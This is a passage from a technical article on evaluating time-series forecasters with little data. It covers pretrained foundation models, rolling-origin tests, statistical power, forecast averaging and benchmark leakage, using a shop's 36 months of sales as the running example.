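Several researchers doubt that pretraining on very different series helps as much as the benchmark results suggest. Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025), in *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, found that accuracy without further training depended heavily on which domains the pretraining data covered. On unfamiliar real data, even pretrained models given further training were not consistently much better than smaller models built for the task. This is compatible with the gains Laglil and colleagues reported, because further training can improve a pretrained model without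 making it better than a small one.

According to Dai and colleagues, Xu and others argued in 2025 that well-chosen autoregressive models could compete with pretrained forecasters on some tasks when both had the same history. Zhang and Gilpin found that an even simpler method, which they call context parroting, could rival pretrained models on simulated physical systems. Context parroting is the nearest-neighbours method with one neighbour, so it suits clean systems that often return close to earlier states, but not noisy series.

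The matched-history results do not refute these findings, because that test included only two baselines, DLinear and PatchTST, both with short inputs. A tuned autoregression with several hundred lags might have done better than either.

Xilin Dai and Qiang Xu, two of the researchers behind the scaling formula, also co-wrote a 2026 position paper arguing that universal forecasting models "rest on a category error" and questioning whether one model can serve every domain. In the terms used above, a collection that mixes sales, traffic and heartbeats has a large $\tau^2$, so a prior learned from it is worth few extra examples until the model has identified the type of series. It can often do this from a long input, but may not be able to from 36 values.

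Li, Chen and Tang (2025), in *Does Scaling Law Apply in Time Series Forecasting?*, argue against large models. Their linear model uses $2HL+2H+4$ parameters for an input of $L$ steps and a horizon of $H$ steps, or 18,628 when both are 96. They report that it forecasts better than transformers and other networks with over 100 times as many parameters, and that adding layers to those networks did not help much. But they trained every model separately on each dataset, so their results support small models when a forecaster has only one dataset to learn from, and provide little evidence about models trained beforehand on other data.

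Financial prices are a hard case for any prior. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested several models on the price of SPY, a fund that follows the US stock market. One day ahead, the error was 0.79% for a random walk with a steady upward drift, 0.80% for TiRex and 0.82% for Chronos-2. At 252 trading days, or about a year, the error was 9.7% for the random walk and 8.3% for TiRex. The longer horizon seems to favour the pretrained model, but a single fund offers few separate years to test on, and a forecast that happened to assume the right trend would do well.

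The one-day result is close to what a good prior should produce. If most price series in the collection moved almost like random walks, the model should forecast little change unless the input gives strong evidence otherwise, which daily prices rarely provide. For such a series, pretraining can at most stop a flexible model from finding patterns in the noise, a mistake that persistence avoids without any training.

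## Choosing between methods when there is little data to test on

A short, noisy sales history is a poor basis for comparing exponential smoothing with a network, just as it is for training them. If the shop tests both methods on its own sales, it cannot use the test months for training, and with so few test months, chance can easily decide which method scores better.

### Rolling-origin evaluation

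Svetunkov (2025) warns in *Rolling Origin* that with a single split into training and test data, called fixed-origin evaluation, an outlier or a shift in level can make a poor model win. Rolling-origin evaluation trains the model on the first $n$ values, forecasts $h$ steps ahead, adds the next value to the training set, and repeats until fewer than $h$ values remain for testing. A series of $T$ values gives $T-n-h+1$ tests.

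| Months before the first forecast | One-step tests | 12-step tests | First training examples, 5-month window | First training examples, 12-month window |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 | 24 | 13 | 7 | 0 |
| 24 | 12 | 1 | 19 | 12 |
| 30 | 6 | 0 | 25 | 18 |

To get 24 one-step tests from its 36 months of data, the shop would have to start with only 12 months for training. A network with a 12-month window would then have no training examples, and seasonal exponential smoothing needs 17 months.

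Testing this way also puts models that need more data at a disadvantage. The training set averages 23.5 months over those 24 tests, but the shop will make its next real forecast with 36. A network with a crossover length of 30 months could therefore do worse in the comparison and still be the better choice for that forecast.

Some forecasters keep the training window at a fixed length by dropping the oldest value each time they add a new one. According to *The cost of ensembling* (2025), most practitioners prefer to let the window grow, especially when series are short. Ordinary cross-validation, which holds out random parts of the data in turn, would test a method on every month. But *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, points out that neighbouring values depend on each other and that many forecasting methods have difficulty with gaps.

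### What 24 test months can show

Suppose the shop does have 24 one-step forecasts from each of two methods, A and B. For each month, it calculates the difference between their squared errors, $d_t = e_{A,t}^2 - e_{B,t}^2$. If these differences have mean $\bar d$ and standard deviation $s_d$, and are independent, a t-test at the 5% level can tell the methods apart only if

$$|\bar d| > 2.07\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{24}} \approx 0.42\,s_d .$$

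If A has an average squared error of 11,600 and B has 10,000, then $\bar d$ is 1,600. With $s_d = 8{,}300$, the test can only distinguish a gap from chance if it is at least about 3,500. So although B's error is 14% lower than A's, the difference could easily be luck.

Noise widens the gap that the test needs. Suppose B forecasts the predictable part of sales exactly and A misses it by $\delta_t$. If the noise is $\varepsilon_t$, then

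$$d_t = (\varepsilon_t+\delta_t)^2 - \varepsilon_t^2 = \delta_t^2 + 2\,\delta_t\,\varepsilon_t .$$

The squared noise cancels, but the product $2\delta_t\varepsilon_t$ remains, and its spread grows in proportion to the noise. The table assumes that A's misses are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 40 units, so the true gap is always $40^2 = 1{,}600$.

| Standard deviation of noise | $s_d$ | Smallest detectable gap, 24 months | Test months needed for a gap of 1,600 |
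|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 2,400 | 1,000 | 12 |
| 50 | 4,600 | 1,900 | 35 |
| 100 | 8,300 | 3,500 | 107 |
| 200 | 16,200 | 6,800 | 395 |

The test would miss the gap about half the time even with the number of months in the last column. Detecting it 80% of the time takes roughly twice as many.

The Diebold–Mariano test is a version of this comparison that can allow for correlation between the differences, which is common at longer horizons because overlapping forecasts share the same shocks. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) gives a standard correction for small samples, which multiplies the test statistic by

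$$\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of forecasts. With 24 forecasts, the factor is 0.98 one step ahead but 0.52 twelve steps ahead, so the uncorrected statistic has to reach almost 4 instead of about 2. The correction does not solve every problem. Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, show that the test becomes less able to detect real gaps as the correlation between differences rises. Beyond a certain point, it also reports gaps that do not exist.

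For some series, even hundreds of tests are too few to show which method is more accurate. The same benchmark compared two groups of neural networks with persistence on 966 trading days of the S&P 500 share index. Persistence had slightly lower errors, but the difference from either group was not statistically significant. The paper rightly attributes this to the test's lack of power rather than to the methods being equally accurate.

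### Trying many settings and keeping the best

A network has many settings, including the look-back window, the number of hidden units, the penalty, the stopping point and the random starting weights. Exponential smoothing has few, and persistence has none. If a researcher tries many settings on the test months and reports the best result, the network has more chances than the other two methods to score well by luck.

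Suppose 20 settings are equally good and each one's average squared error has a standard error of 1,700, as in the shop's example. If the measurement errors are independent, the best-scoring setting will look better than it is by 1.87 standard errors on average, or about 3,200. Scores from the same months are usually correlated, and a correlation of 0.75 reduces the expected overstatement to 1,600, which is still enough to hide a true disadvantage of that size.

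The remedy is to choose settings on earlier months and use the last months only once, to compare the methods. With 36 months of data, the shop might train on the first 24, choose settings on the next six and compare methods on the last six, but six months are too few for either purpose.

Researchers can introduce the same bias when they choose which datasets to report. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Roque and others in which 46% of the models could be made to look best by picking four suitable datasets. The choice of datasets changed the rankings of deep learning models more than those of classical methods.

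### Ways to avoid holding back data

The corrected Akaike criterion (AICc) lets a forecaster use the whole series for training. For a regression with normally distributed errors,

$$\text{AICc} = T\ln\!\left(\frac{\text{SSE}}{T}\right) + 2k + \frac{2k(k+1)}{T-k-1},$$

where SSE is the sum of squared training errors, $T$ is the number of examples and $k$ is the number of estimated quantities, including the noise variance. The model with the lowest value wins. The last term is the small-sample correction, which grows rapidly as $k$ approaches $T$.

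With the shop's 31 examples, an AR(5) model has to cut the squared training error of a constant forecast by 37% to get a lower AICc. Without the small-sample correction, 28% would be enough. The quadratic version, with 21 coefficients, would need a cut of 99.5%. For the MLP with 78 weights, the correction's denominator is negative, so AICc is meaningless. AICc counts every weight as a full parameter, even when a penalty tightly constrains it, so it is unsuitable for heavily regularised networks. It also cannot compare a model of monthly sales with a model of monthly changes, because their training errors measure different things.

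AICc makes mistakes on simple models too. In simulations by Montero-Manso and Scharth, it selected a seasonal model for about 9% of the series that had no seasonal pattern, compared with 1.5% for a network trained to recognise the correct form. But AICc is designed to choose a model that forecasts well, and a weak false pattern may do the forecasts little harm.

Another approach is to train each method on increasingly long parts of the history and extend its learning curve to the full length. This works best when errors fall smoothly, as they did in the medical datasets with tens of thousands of rows. Suppose the shop trains an AR(1) model on its first 18 months and then its first 30, and tests both versions on the last six. The formula for estimation error predicts an improvement of about $0.05\sigma^2$, but the standard error of the measured improvement is about $0.18\sigma^2$, so the curve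 could easily slope the wrong way. Cerqueira and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging their learning curves over 90 series.

Similar series can supply more tests. If the shop's chain has 40 branches with 24 test months each, and their error differences are independent, the smallest detectable gap falls from 3,500 to about 550. If shared shocks give those differences a correlation of 0.3 between branches, it falls only to about 2,000, which is still more than the true gap of 1,600. The result applies to the average branch, not necessarily to this shop. A shop without a chain could look at published results for series with a similar length, noise level and seasonal pattern, but it would have to judge how similar they are.

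### Averaging forecasts as a hedge

If the tests cannot identify the better method, the shop can average the two forecasts. Let $f_A$ and $f_B$ be the forecasts and $e_A$ and $e_B$ their errors. Then

$$\left(\frac{e_A+e_B}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{e_A^2+e_B^2}{2} - \frac{(f_A-f_B)^2}{4}.$$

The squared error of the averaged forecast is therefore never larger than the mean of the two methods' squared errors. In the example above, choosing the wrong method gives a squared error of 1,600, while averaging gives 400.

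It seems natural to give more weight to the method that has done better. Let $w$ be the weight on the first of two unbiased forecasts, let $V^*$ be the error variance with the best weight $w^*$, and let $\Delta$ be the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. The combined error is $e_2 + w(e_1-e_2)$, so its variance is a quadratic in $w$:

$$\text{Var}(e_c) = V^* + (w-w^*)^2\,\Delta .$$

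Equal weights therefore add $(\tfrac12-w^*)^2\Delta$ to the best possible error. An estimated weight $\hat w$ that is right on average, and independent of the new errors, adds $\text{Var}(\hat w)\,\Delta$. It does better than equal weights only if

$$\text{Var}(\hat w) < \left(w^*-\tfrac12\right)^2 .$$

Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues derive the same extra term in *The forecast combination puzzle* and use it to explain why sophisticated weights often lose to a plain average. Estimating $w$ is a regression with one coefficient, so with $n$ past forecasts it adds about $V^*/n$ to the expected squared error. Suppose the two methods have error variances of 10,000 and 12,000, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8.

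| Forecast | Expected squared error |
|---|---:|
| First method alone | 10,000 |
| Second method alone | 12,000 |
| Best weights (0.72 and 0.28), if known | 9,658 |
| Equal weights | 9,882 |
| Weights estimated from 24 months | 10,060 |

The best weights would beat the first method alone, but the estimated weights do worse than it and overtake equal weights only after about 43 months.

Claeskens and colleagues tested the explanation by simulating autoregressive series and estimating the weights from 30 values. When the two forecasts were about equally good, estimating the best weights raised the error variance by about 3–4%, close to what $V^*/n$ predicts. When one forecast was much better, estimated weights lowered the error variance by up to about 15%. They say that estimated weights generally lowered it in this second group, but their figures show that the estimated best weights raised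 it in seven of the 13 cases. A simpler formula, which ignores the correlation between the two forecasts' errors, lowered it in ten. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, had already recommended ignoring these correlations.

Estimation error may not be the whole explanation. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) notes that the best weights can also change over time. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) adds that tests rarely detect a difference in accuracy between two weightings of the same forecasts, because the weights must differ greatly before that difference stands out from the variability of the forecasts.

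Recent work still finds equal weights hard to beat. Montero-Manso and Scharth trained a network on mixtures of ARIMA and exponential smoothing. It does not estimate weights from each series' past errors, and it beat an equal average on 50.7% of the yearly M4 series, 59.1% of yearly tourism series and 48.2% of the yearly M1 series. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* gives more support to estimated weights, reporting that a simple correction makes many poorly performing combinations competitive.

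Equal weights are a poor choice when one of the methods is very bad. In *REATS* (2026), a study of ways to combine neural forecasters, an average of small models had a higher error than the best single model because the models varied enormously in quality. The shop should therefore drop any method that does far worse than persistence before averaging the rest.

### Test series that a model has already seen

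Another problem is that a pretrained forecaster's training data may include the test series, which Meyer and colleagues call direct leakage. In indirect leakage, the model was trained on related series from the same period, such as another country's share prices during the crash of 2020. Either can make a model look better than it would in real use, where future data isn't available for training.

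Meyer and colleagues traced the data behind 22 pretrained models and found 401 datasets, of which only 6% had never appeared in any model's training. Duplicates are hard to find because datasets circulate under different names, scales and time intervals.

In an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz on public transport in Madrid, a model forecast metro use without having trained on any metro data. When its training data included bus, road and train use from the test period, its average error fell from 439 to 248, a 43% drop. This is close to a worst case, since nearly all the training series moved together with metro use.

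In their own experiment, Meyer and colleagues trained a small transformer on 484 series, including seven share indices, and used it to forecast an eighth index during the 2020 crash. Extending the training data for the seven indices through 2020 cut the average error up to the start of May from about 217 to 190, and it helped in eight of ten training runs. It made almost no difference later in the year. The experiment covers only one event, but it shows that a few related series can affect forecasts even when they are a small part of the training data.

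Direct leakage may have a smaller effect. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, compared Chronos's forecasts for US rain gauges in its training data with its forecasts for nearby gauges outside that data. They measured cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to what happened. After adjusting for how hard each gauge was to forecast, they put the advantage from training on a gauge's own record at no more than about 5–6%. This bound depends on the adjustment being right, and the study could reliably have detected only an advantage of 11.5% or more. The bound also does not cover indirect leakage, because both groups could have benefited from other records of the same storms.

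Yang and colleagues then added copies of series to the training data of six models. Five needed 8 to 80 exposures before they forecast the copied series detectably better, and the sixth showed no effect after 320. Chronos's original training covered each day of the rain records only about once, which may explain the small advantage. TimesFM was more sensitive and also benefited clearly from near-copies and from blends with other series.

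Leakage favours whichever model was trained on more data from the test period, so it can distort comparisons between a pretrained model and a method trained only on the target series, or between two pretrained models with different training data. It cannot explain why Chronos-2 did worse than exponential smoothing on most horizons in the M1 competition data, since any leakage would have helped Chronos-2. The shop's private sales are unlikely to be in a pretrained model's training data, but national retail figures for the same months may be.

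The safest test uses only data recorded after every model's training data ends. *TS-Arena* (2025) goes further and requires models to submit forecasts before the outcomes exist. Its first results, however, came from past energy data for 2025, with each pretrained model entering only after its release. Chronos-Bolt, which took part in nearly all the rounds, had a MASE of 0.72, compared with 0.98 for the seasonal naive method. Leakage therefore does not fully explain the advantage of pretrained models. But every series had 1,000 past values, and the comparison included neither exponential smoothing nor ARIMA.

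The top models' ratings in *TS-Arena* also had overlapping uncertainty intervals. *TS-Arena* calculated them by shuffling the order of the rounds, not by sampling different rounds, so they do not measure how much the ranking depends on which days it tested.

A fall in accuracy after a model's release does not prove leakage, because newer data may be harder to forecast, although in the rain study they were easier. Comparing several models on the same dates helps separate the two explanations. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) tested models on internet search trends from before and after June 2024, when the training data of two language models ended. The language models' errors rose by about 13%, while those of two forecasting models, whose training data excluded both periods, changed by less than 2%.

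New data accumulate slowly in a monthly series. By early December 2026, the shop has only three full months of sales since Google released TimesFM-3 in August. The shop can save each method's forecast every month before the sales figures are known, which would give it 24 leakage-free tests after two years.
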